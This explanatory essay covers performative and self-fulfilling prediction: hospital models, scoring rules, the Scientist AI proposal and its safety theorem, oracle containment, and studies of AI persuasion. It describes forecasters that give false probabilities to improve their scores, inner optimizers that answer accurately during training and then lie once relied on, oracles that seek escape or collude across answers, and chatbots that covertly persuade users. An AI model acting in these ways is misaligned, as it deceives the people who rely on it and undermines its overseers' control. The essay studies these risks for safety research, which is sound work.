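Retraining can also hide harm that a calibration check would have revealed. A model retrained on the hospital's recent records would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20 per cent chance of survival. The hospital would keep refusing them radiotherapy, 20 per cent would survive, and the model would be calibrated and performatively stable.

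Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar sequence involving ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model puts the chance for similar patients at zero. Even if ECMO had improved, the hospital's records wouldn't show that these patients could now benefit.

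*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, by King and Mertens (2023), identifies the general problem as a missing error signal. People and machines usually learn of a mistake when a prediction turns out false, but a self-fulfilling prediction turns out true. The problem remains even when the prediction doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because they predict that a patient will die, and the patient would have died anyway, the prediction did not cause the death, but nobody can learn from the death whether the prediction was right.

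*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that hospitals could limit the damage by giving less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer models that predict how a patient would do under each treatment, since the hospital needed to know who would benefit from radiotherapy, not who would live longest. The most reliable check is a trial that gives randomly chosen doctors or hospitals access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other patients in the trial.

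The radiotherapy and ECMO cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often real hospitals have this problem. But in simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that it can arise without unusually large treatment effects.

### Why good scoring rules don't guarantee honesty

Squared error normally encourages honesty because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to score best by stating the probability they believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, and the concert example shows how it can fail when the forecast does.

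*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues) shows that choosing a different scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which some other forecast has a better expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, errors often exceeded 5 to 10 per cent.

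For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, provided there is a known limit to how strongly forecasts affect events. But these rules are impractical because they must penalise a small error near one probability enormously more than the same error near another. A model trained with such a rule might become very inaccurate where the penalties are low. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero in every case.

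There may also be several honest forecasts with very different consequences. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all accurate, because publishing any one of them makes it true. With retraining, a forecast that starts below 60 per cent settles at 10 per cent, and one that starts above 60 per cent settles at 90 per cent. What happens to the bank could therefore depend on the first forecast the newspaper happened to publish.

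A forecaster that minimised expected squared error, taking its own influence into account, would announce that a run was certain. The true probability of a run would then be 94.6 per cent and the expected error 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of either 10 or 90 per cent. Expected squared error can be just as low for a failing bank as for a safe one, as long as the result is equally predictable.

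Oesterheld and colleagues recommend training that holds the event's probability fixed while adjusting the forecast, then updates the probability and repeats. The forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the event. Repeated retraining works this way, and so does gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks in small steps. Under suitable conditions, both lead to honest forecasts. Neither ensures that the forecast is good for the bank, but the system isn't choosing between a run and no run to improve its score.

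### Whether a predictor would seek such forecasts

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is about a machine built to answer questions as accurately as possible. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* summarises the story's worries. People act on the machine's answers, so stocks rise if it predicts they will. The machine might favour an oppressive world because such a world is easy to predict. Part of the machine might also start manipulating people for other purposes, and survive training because it was useful enough to make up for the errors it introduced.

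The article also gives a real example, a forecast from the summer of 2014 of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. The forecast proved far too high, but it may have helped to prompt the international response that contained the disease. The article also quotes a paper on election polls, which found that there is always at least one forecast that would come true without changing the winner. There may also be forecasts that come true only because they change the winner.

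These examples show that forecasts can affect events, but they don't settle whether a machine would use that influence deliberately. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, the forum user John_Maxwell (2019) argued that by default it wouldn't. The machine's model of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, but the machine wouldn't recognise that object as itself. It also couldn't use a forecast as an input to that same forecast. It would probably need special code that identified it in its own model of the world before it could look for forecasts that would make themselves true.

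The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger disagreed, arguing that training tends to favour simple models. A machine that had to predict its own behaviour could store a separate description of how it makes predictions or reuse the machinery it already has. Reuse is simpler, and a machine that did this would in effect be treating the Predict-O-Matic as itself. John_Maxwell replied that machines don't automatically understand their own workings, just as people don't understand their brains simply by having them.

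Even if Hubinger is right, a machine can know what it is about to say without having a reason to exploit that knowledge. Lukas Finnveden's point about what training rewards is more useful here. If a machine's forecasts affect the data used to judge it, training could favour versions that find self-fulfilling answers. This probably won't happen if the machine learns only from records it can't affect and then stops learning. The unit test by Krueger and colleagues partly supports this, because their predictor rarely distorted its forecasts without an outer loop.

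Demski thought the line between seeking self-fulfilling forecasts and falling into them was blurry. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to do what it says. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next answers reinforce it. Together, the person and the machine arrive at highly self-fulfilling forecasts, although the learning algorithm never searched for them. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it may skip straight to the end result, and some of the search will then take place inside it. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell accepted that even a machine that didn't recognise itself might make self-fulfilling forecasts, for example if it believed that extremely good predictors existed.

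Ordinary retraining can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, such as the 90 per cent chance of a bank run, without comparing it with the alternatives. A system that seeks the best score compares the results of different forecasts and picks the highest-scoring one, which may not be self-fulfilling. In the concert example, retraining arrives at the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.571, while the score-seeking system picks the false forecast of 0.625.

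### Misaligned predictors and misused ones

The radiotherapy model is best described as an accurate tool that the hospital misused. It correctly ranked patients by how long they would live, which was what the hospital wanted to predict. The hospital's mistake was to assume that the patients who would live longest would also benefit most from treatment. If a company sold the model and the treatment rule together as a way to find patients who would benefit, the product would have a bad target, like the health-risk score that predicted costs.

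Predictive policing combines the two problems. King and Mertens explain that when software predicts a lot of crime in an area, the police send more patrols there and record more crime, whether or not more has taken place. The patrols therefore make recorded crime an even worse proxy for actual crime and make the prediction look correct.

The forecaster that announces that a bank run is certain is misaligned. Its designers wanted honest probabilities, and it reliably gives false ones because of their effect on the world. A test for this would be to tell the forecaster that its answer will stay sealed until the event is over. A score-seeking forecaster would then answer honestly, because a false answer would no longer help its score. The radiotherapy model would give the same prediction whether or not anyone would read it. So would a newspaper AI that had merely settled at 90 per cent, so it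 isn't misaligned in this sense, even though its forecast could ruin the bank.

None of these verdicts depends on the output being a number. In a 1960s experiment, researchers told teachers that certain pupils, in fact picked at random, would soon make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later, those pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than their classmates'. The prediction came true because the teachers believed it, although King and Mertens cite a review that warns against overstating the size of such effects.

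Language models are also trained with a scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. In pretraining, the model can't affect the text it predicts, because people have already written it, so training doesn't reward dishonesty. That could change if developers scored a model on text that people wrote after reading its answers. The special rules for yes-or-no questions wouldn't help a language model, which has tens of thousands of possible tokens to predict, but they wouldn't help a numerical forecast with three possible outcomes either.

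Text might still make the problem worse by being more persuasive. If the website published a convincing article about the concert instead of a bare number, its influence on ticket buyers might rise from 0.3 to 0.4, giving q = 0.4 + 0.4p. The forecast with the lowest expected error would then be 100 per cent, although the true probability would be 80 per cent.

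## Agency and the case for a predictor without goals

If a forecaster predicts a bank run because the prediction could cause one and so improve its score, it is choosing an output for its effect on the world. It has some agency, even though it outputs only a number. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several collaborators think developers could build a very capable predictor with almost no agency. Their proposal, the Scientist AI, is a detailed argument that prediction can be safe.

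### Two ways to define an agent

Bengio and colleagues measure agency by a system's affordances (the actions open to it), goal-directedness and intelligence. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates affordances by comparing a weighing scale, which can only display weights, with a language model that can send emails and run code. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

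A chess engine is goal-directed in this sense because it favours winning over losing. An ordinary classifier isn't, because its training only rewards it for matching the labels. But on this definition a classifier does have a preference if its developers count one class twice as heavily as the other. Suppose a program estimates the probability p that a scan shows a tumour, and training penalises it by −w·log p when there is a tumour and by −log(1 − p) when there isn't. If the true probability is q, the answer with the lowest expected penalty is

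p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

When w is 1, the best answer is the true probability, but when w is 2 and the true probability is 30 per cent, the best answer is about 46 per cent. A hospital might well want this, since missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm. A preference is therefore not alarming in itself, and this classifier can only assign a number to a scan.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues claimed that a system needs all three properties to be dangerous in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Fornasiere and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, claim only that removing one substantially reduces the risk. This is easier to defend, because a system with enough intelligence and affordances might acquire goals that nobody gave it.

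Economists and computer scientists often use a behavioural definition instead. In decision theory, a rational agent is anything that acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose whatever, given those beliefs, would best satisfy its preferences on average, regardless of what happens inside it. Taken literally, this definition covers far too much, since a stone acts as though it prefers to stay where it is. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* offers a more useful behavioural sign of intention, which is reliably producing an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never produce. For example, if a robot wandering at random would be at its charger 1 per cent of the time, the probability of finding it there by luck at the end of ten out of ten independent trials is 1 in 10²⁰.

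The table applies both approaches to four kinds of system.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence | Reliably reaches outcomes that are unlikely by chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with ordinary training | One label per case | None | Narrow | No |
| Feed ranker | The order of posts, for very many people | Favours engagement | Narrow | In simulations, when trained on long-run clicks |
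| Pretrained language model | Text | None, as a model of its training text | Broad | When the prompt calls for someone who would |
| Assistant with tools | Text, code, files, emails | Instilled by later training and instructions | Broad | Often |

The ranker's preference comes from the weights its owner chose, not from its predictions. The language model is harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues say that a model of human text has no goal, but that a program can write a goal into the model's prompt at every turn and carry out whatever the model predicts a person with that goal would do. The combination behaves like an agent even though training gave the model no preferences.

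Someone who cares about consequences could reasonably call a system an agent if it acts as though it had goals. This behavioural definition is more useful than the three-part one to an inspector, who can watch what a system does but has no good way of confirming that it lacks preferences. A designer would get more use from the three-part definition, because it identifies what to remove.

### How the Scientist AI would learn

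LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that the statement is true. The design tries to block two ways today's models may pick up goals. The models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward them for the effects their answers have on raters.

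To prevent imitation, the developers would rewrite the training data, which they call contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems would be entered as facts. Nearly everything else would be entered as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become the true statement that Ptolemy wrote it. Whether the claim itself is true would be a latent variable, which the Predictor never observes and has to infer.

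Suppose the Predictor gives even odds that a chemical is toxic. The manufacturer's brochure would call it safe either way, so the brochure is no evidence. A careful laboratory would report toxicity 80 per cent of the time if the chemical were toxic and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. If the laboratory does report it, the probability rises to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89 per cent

A thousand copies of the brochure would not change this figure, but they would make an ordinary language model more likely to write that the chemical is safe. The Predictor would have to learn from the rest of its data how reliable each source is.

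A second component, the Explainer, generates possible explanations for a record. If the record is of someone making a claim, one explanation must be that the claim is true. The Predictor then assigns a probability to each explanation. This trains it to estimate whether claims are true in subjects such as politics, where the data contain many claims but few measurements.

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining a prior with the data:

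P(statement | question, data)

The prior favours theories with short descriptions, halving a theory's probability for each extra bit of length. The posterior averages over all theories that still fit the data. If two theories explain the evidence equally well and only one implies that a drug is lethal, the answer reflects both, whereas an ordinary network's answer might reflect only the other theory. The developers call an answer honest, even if it is wrong, when only the prior, the data and the available theories determine it.

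The third part of the design is meant to avoid giving the Predictor an incentive to choose answers for their effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates this incentive with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right. The developers want the Predictor's training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that nothing in training may reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out keeping whichever version forecast most accurately in deployment, a process similar to the outer loop that led Krueger and colleagues' simple predictors to distort their forecasts. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of an answer if someone asks about them.

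*Safety from Honesty* also gives a mathematical version of this requirement, based on swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast of an upward step becomes the actual chance of one, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the number towards any value and still be accurate. But swapping up and down throughout the example must also swap a consequence-invariant predictor's forecasts. If it gives a 70 per cent chance of a rise when the number is 3, it must give a 30 per cent chance of a rise when the number is −3. It therefore can't always steer towards 5, because that would require forecasts above 50 per cent at both 3 and −3.

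The Predictor could still always steer towards zero, as the paper acknowledges, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. The protection therefore covers only the kinds of steering that the available symmetries rule out. The developers also require symmetry of the training process rather than of every partly trained Predictor, since a partly trained one will make asymmetric mistakes.

Code separate from the Predictor decides whether to release an answer. LawZero's example is a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates the probability at 55 per cent. The system then uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of serious harm if the user sees that figure and if the user gets no answer. If releasing the figure adds too much risk, as it would with a 30 per cent chance of harm, the system withholds it. When more than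 one forecast would come true if published, the same code chooses between them using rules that people can inspect.

### What the safety theorem bounds

A Predictor that exactly matched the posterior would be honest by definition, but no real training run would get that far. The theorem in *Safety from Honesty*, published in July 2026, concerns the imperfect Predictors produced along the way. At any step of training,

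probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with the safeguard in place, raises the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen amount compared with a Predictor that never answers. If that amount is 1 and the harm would otherwise have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the highest acceptable probability is about 2.7 in 10,000.

Suppose we sort a vast number of randomly initialised Predictors into groups by how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

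The press release for LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the paper's argument a formal safety case. That case depends almost entirely on the arguments that dangerous Predictors are rare and that training doesn't favour them, because the proof takes only a few lines once one assumes that C exists, and the bound is useful only if C × R is small.

The researchers argue that few Predictors would cause serious harm, because doing so would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the Predictor screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 healthy users would take 100 wrongly approved replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a group would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't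 assume independence.

Independence seems doubtful, though. A Predictor that consistently underestimated the harm done by flattering replies could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that one flaw. If one Predictor in a million had that flaw, R would be at least about one in a million. The paper acknowledges that the estimate could be badly wrong if harmful errors lie in directions where a network can vary a lot without increasing its loss.

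The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance. If nothing in training rewards harmful effects, training can favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for instance because danger happens to correlate with a feature that reduces the loss. This is plausible but can't be assumed. Nobody can currently calculate C or R directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one group could disprove a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

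The theorem also leaves out harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, from people who misuse accurate answers, and from agents that use the Predictor as a component. It measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so if the data contain no sign that two medicines interact badly, a Predictor that approves the combination counts as safe.

Small risks can also add up. A thousand answers that each raised the odds of harm by 0.1 per cent would together multiply those odds by about 2.7. The researchers must therefore also assume that even a perfect Predictor's answers, taken together, would stay within the limit.

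### Predicting agents without copying them

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and four others, identifies a danger for predictors. It considers a language model that chooses each output only because it is the best available prediction, never to make later predictions easier. Such a model wouldn't try to turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would.

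Suppose a user shows the model a description of a researcher starting a project and asks for the results a year later. To answer, the model has to estimate who or what did the work. If it predicts that an AI with bad aims did it, an accurate answer will reproduce what that AI would have written. The user may not know which author the model is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues propose wording requests so that the model predicts trustworthy people, and they consider this the safest known way to get somewhat superhuman work out of such models.

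The difficulty arises because a language model predicts what it would observe. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example in which a model predicts what a camera guarding a diamond will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a convincing image of it in front of the camera, the correct prediction is still that the camera will show a diamond. The Scientist AI is supposed to assess whether the diamond itself is there. Similarly, someone could ask it whether a research result is true instead of asking for the paper an imagined author would write. The author's aims would then matter only as evidence about the author's reliability.

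This is a good reply if the Predictor learns the difference between truth and what people say. It might instead learn that "X is true" means roughly "a careful expert would assert X". The two meanings agree on nearly all the data, so this would be another case where the training examples fit more than one rule. *Safety from Honesty* argues that truth is the better explanation because one fact can account for many people's statements, measurements and translations. But the paper treats this as an assumption to test, and says the design only partly solves the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

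Questions about agents are also hard to avoid. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could refuse them, since asking what an expert chemist would do is an easy way to get a recipe, but this would rule out many questions about economics and politics. The safeguard itself also has to predict what people will do with an answer.

### A goal inside the predictor

Training selects a network for its outputs, not for how it produces them. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how this could produce an inner optimizer, a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one used in training. Such a predictor could give accurate answers throughout training because accuracy served its objective, then give false ones once people relied on it. Consequence-invariance removes the direct reward for such an objective,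 but one could still arise by accident.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues list many things a language model might be internally, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent seeking power. They are still fairly hopeful about prediction, which they consider the easiest known case for getting a network to adopt the intended objective, because that objective is so simple.

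Bengio and colleagues also argue that a theory of the world containing hidden instructions for an agent would need a longer description, and that ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable under the prior. They add that a network with limited computing power would have to make worse predictions to plan a takeover. Both arguments suggest that training would penalise hidden goals, but neither establishes how large the penalty would be. The first argument concerns the theories in the posterior, whereas an inner optimizer would sit in the network's weights, where a plan that ran only on rare occasions might be penalised very little.

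*Safety from Honesty* tries to make its case without settling what is inside the network. A dangerous Predictor must underestimate harm on the questions that matter, and the theorem counts it as dangerous for doing so, whatever the cause. The training loss must also give real weight to those questions, so that the errors can't all fall where training would overlook them. This approach is sensible, but assuming independent mistakes would be most misleading if the network contained an inner optimizer. A single mechanism that recognised opportunities and lied about them would coordinate all 10,000 errors. If it could also tell training questions from real ones, a training run that tested only a sample of questions might hardly penalise it.

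### Tool AI and agent AI

AI researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether developers could avoid the dangers of agents by building only tools, which give information and leave people to act on it. The standard objection is that people will turn the tools into agents. Bengio and colleagues agree that this could happen to the Scientist AI. A user could write a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answers and feeds the results into the next question. Even without such a program, someone who asked how to cure cancer might get a plan whose first step is to build an agent.

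There would be strong reasons to turn a predictor into an agent. An agent can work without waiting for a person, and Bengio and colleagues themselves describe how competition between companies and countries favours more autonomous systems. Some critics add that a system can't learn what causes what without acting on the world. The proposed solution is for the Scientist AI to suggest experiments and for people to carry them out. It would estimate which experiment would best distinguish the theories that still fit the data, and the results would go into a later dataset. This separates learning from acting, but a laboratory that waited for human approval at every step could fall behind one that didn't.

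The developers don't rule out agents, as long as the Predictor checks each action that the outer code proposes. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The system compares the Predictor's forecasts with safety limits before allowing the installation, and can request human approval or choose a safer alternative. The paper adds that the system would still need independent verification and operational controls.

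Using the Predictor this way exposes it to over-optimization, as with a reward model. Even if it wrongly approved only one in 10,000 harmful plans, an agent that kept proposing different plans could eventually find a harmful one that passed. The agent's search would make the Predictor's errors dangerous even though the Predictor had no goal and the errors were not deliberate.

Bengio and colleagues say that the safeguard must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and that laws and treaties will be needed as well as technical measures. A capable safeguard would make fewer mistakes, but a persistent agent could still look for those that remain. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor.

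### From requirements to a working system

Much of the Scientist AI is still a list of requirements. *Safety from Honesty* specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished method. Sorting a news report or a company's accounts into observations and claims would take judgement, and the program doing the sorting could make systematic mistakes. Exact Bayesian inference is also impossible at this scale, so the Predictor would have to approximate it. In response, the developers propose to use wide safety margins and withhold uncertain answers, which would make the system safer but less useful.

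Consequence-invariance may also be hard to maintain. Fornasiere and colleagues want to train the Predictor on questions such as how likely an event would be if the Predictor gave a particular answer, but they say that evaluating those questions accurately is an open problem. Nobody has yet worked out exactly how the mathematical requirement relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences. A company could also break the rule without changing any training code, by building several Predictors and keeping the one whose advice made customers the most money.

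In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt an existing language model to estimate whether an action is harmful. Such a model has already learned to imitate people, which is one of the two sources of unwanted goals that the full design is meant to avoid, so they want to train the long-term version from scratch. An adapted model might still be a useful safeguard, and experiments with one could test parts of the theory, but it wouldn't automatically satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

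### Why the training matters more than the output

Even if all these problems have solutions, the Scientist AI wouldn't show that predictive systems are safe as a class. A Predictor trained on fixed records and a forecaster selected for the accuracy of its published forecasts could both give a bank a 90 per cent chance of a run. If the published forecast caused the run, selection for accuracy would reward the forecaster for it, but training on fixed records would give the Predictor no such reward.

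The design is also not purely predictive. The Explainer generates hypotheses and arguments, and Fornasiere and colleagues say it needn't be as neutral as the Predictor, because the Predictor judges what it produces. In principle, one could even recover a language model's next-word predictions from the Predictor's probabilities. The developers require that the effects of the Predictor's answers never shape its training. If a company further trained a finished Predictor on how customers responded, it would still output probabilities, but the argument for its safety would no longer apply.

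## Output size and deployment autonomy

The case for the Scientist AI rests on its training, while an older argument that prediction is safe concerns only what a system can output. A system that can answer only yes or no has two ways to affect the world, however capable it is, while one that can write text has an enormous number. If this argument holds, a score is safer than a paragraph even when both come from models with the same training.

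### Oracles with a short list of answers

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would get the highest possible reward by escaping its confinement. They also assume that at least one answer it could write would eventually lead people to release it. An oracle that is free to write anything would choose that answer.

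Their "low-bandwidth oracle" must instead choose from a list of answers that its designers believe are safe. The escape message isn't on the list, so the oracle does best by giving the most useful answer available. In the extreme version, it answers a single question with yes or no. For longer answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that.

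For example, L could be a list of companies, with the question being whose shares will do best over the next week. The oracle's reward is

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's actual rank. With 100 companies, the best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

The short list does not improve the oracle's goals, and the oracle would still escape if it could. Limiting output therefore reduces the damage a misaligned system can do but does not make misalignment less likely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* similarly contrasts the Scientist AI, which should never develop preferences, with earlier oracle research, which tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence.

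Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that the oracle maximize only the reward for its next answer. An oracle rewarded over many questions could give a series of harmless answers that together led to its release. Two oracles could do the same. Suppose the designers trust any 5-bit message, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The designers can avoid this by checking and rewarding the first answer before asking for the second, but only if the question divides into parts that can be checked separately.

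A short list also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this kind of oracle least suitable for questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. But more freedom can make the problem worse. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that if an oracle is rewarded for answers that come true and has a lot of freedom in phrasing, it may word its answer so that it becomes self-fulfilling.

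Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design doesn't limit the length of answers. Their "counterfactual oracle" gets a reward only on rare occasions when nobody sees its answer and an automatic system compares the answer with what happens. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it gets no reward when anyone reads its answer. They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company due to make 6 would therefore make 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero for unseen forecasts but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what would happen if nobody read them. Developers can thus remove the incentive to manipulate people without shortening the answers,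 but the forecasts won't account for the effects of publishing them.

### Counting the possible outputs

The size of an output in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. For a page that shows 10 items in order from a catalogue of 1,000, this is

log₂(1,000 × 999 × … × 991) ≈ 99.6

and for a reply of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it is at most

500 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 8,300

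The second figure is an upper limit because nearly all sequences of tokens are gibberish, which a language model would almost never write.

| Output | Possible outputs | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Ordered page of 10 items from 1,000 | About 10³⁰ | About 100 bits |
| Reply of 500 tokens | At most 10²⁵⁰⁰ | At most about 8,300 bits |

The low-bandwidth oracle is safe only if people can rule out dangerous answers in advance. They can do this by reading every possible answer when there are 32, but not when there are 10³⁰ possible pages. A feed ranker is a predictive system, but like the chatbot, it has too many possible outputs for people to check.

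Still, someone could check each of the 1,000 items, and reordering them would add no new sentences, whereas a chatbot can write something nobody has checked. This is an advantage of selecting over writing, at least for a shop or a film library. It helps less on a social network, where users add new posts all the time.

Counting bits per output also leaves out repetition. Someone who opens ten pages of a feed a day receives 8,300 bits of ranking, as much as in one long chatbot reply, in a little over eight days. A ranker that serves a billion pages a day outputs 100 billion bits a day. A yes-or-no model that screens 10,000 loan applicants outputs 10,000 bits, which is enough to refuse nearly everyone from certain neighbourhoods while the overall approval rate looks normal.

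Repeated choices add up to harm only if something coordinates them, such as a bad target or a reward for long-run results. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a simulated news recommender with a reward for long-run results, and it learned to polarize partisan users with 30 choices among three sources, or less than 48 bits per user. Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition that an oracle's objective cover only its next answer would exclude this recommender, but it would also exclude any system whose owner selects it for long-run engagement.

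The number of bits in a system's output measures how many options it has, not what each option does. A program that outputs "open" or "closed" for the gates of a dam has a one-bit output, the smallest possible, and could flood a town. Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that a yes or no would lead to an oracle's release, which is reasonable when people decide what to do with the answer.

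### Persuasion by text

A system that produces text can argue for an option, while one that produces a ranking can only place it higher or lower. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares how ranking and arguing affect the same decision. In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the promoted books, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

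| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy at spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

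Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade people added 34.4 percentage points, with the same catalogue and interface. This is good evidence that the ability to write increases what a system can do to its users.

However, the experiment used a weak form of ranking. The search engine moved randomly chosen books up the page, whereas a commercial ranker learns what each person is likely to click. The stakes were also low, since fewer than four in ten participants preferred their book to a dollar. And the chatbots were following instructions, so the results show how much influence a misaligned chatbot might have but not how likely a chatbot is to be misaligned.

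Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, went further and varied the size of the output. They had AI systems and people try to change strangers' views on British policy issues in typed conversations that typically lasted about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics. Some debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI and see what it would have said in their place. When they tried again, they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did.

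The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to about the same length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims changed more minds.

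This supports the argument that smaller outputs have less effect. But the researchers restricted length and speed together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The effect also didn't shrink in proportion to the output. The restricted AI wrote about a fifth as many words per reply but still moved opinion by nearly 10 points.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell them apart, so a system that gained from misleading people could do so more easily with more words. In another of the experiments, an AI also influenced behavior, persuading people to give a charity about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than they otherwise would have, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. But among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

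All these participants knew they were in a conversation about the issue. A misaligned chatbot would more plausibly push its view while helping with something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

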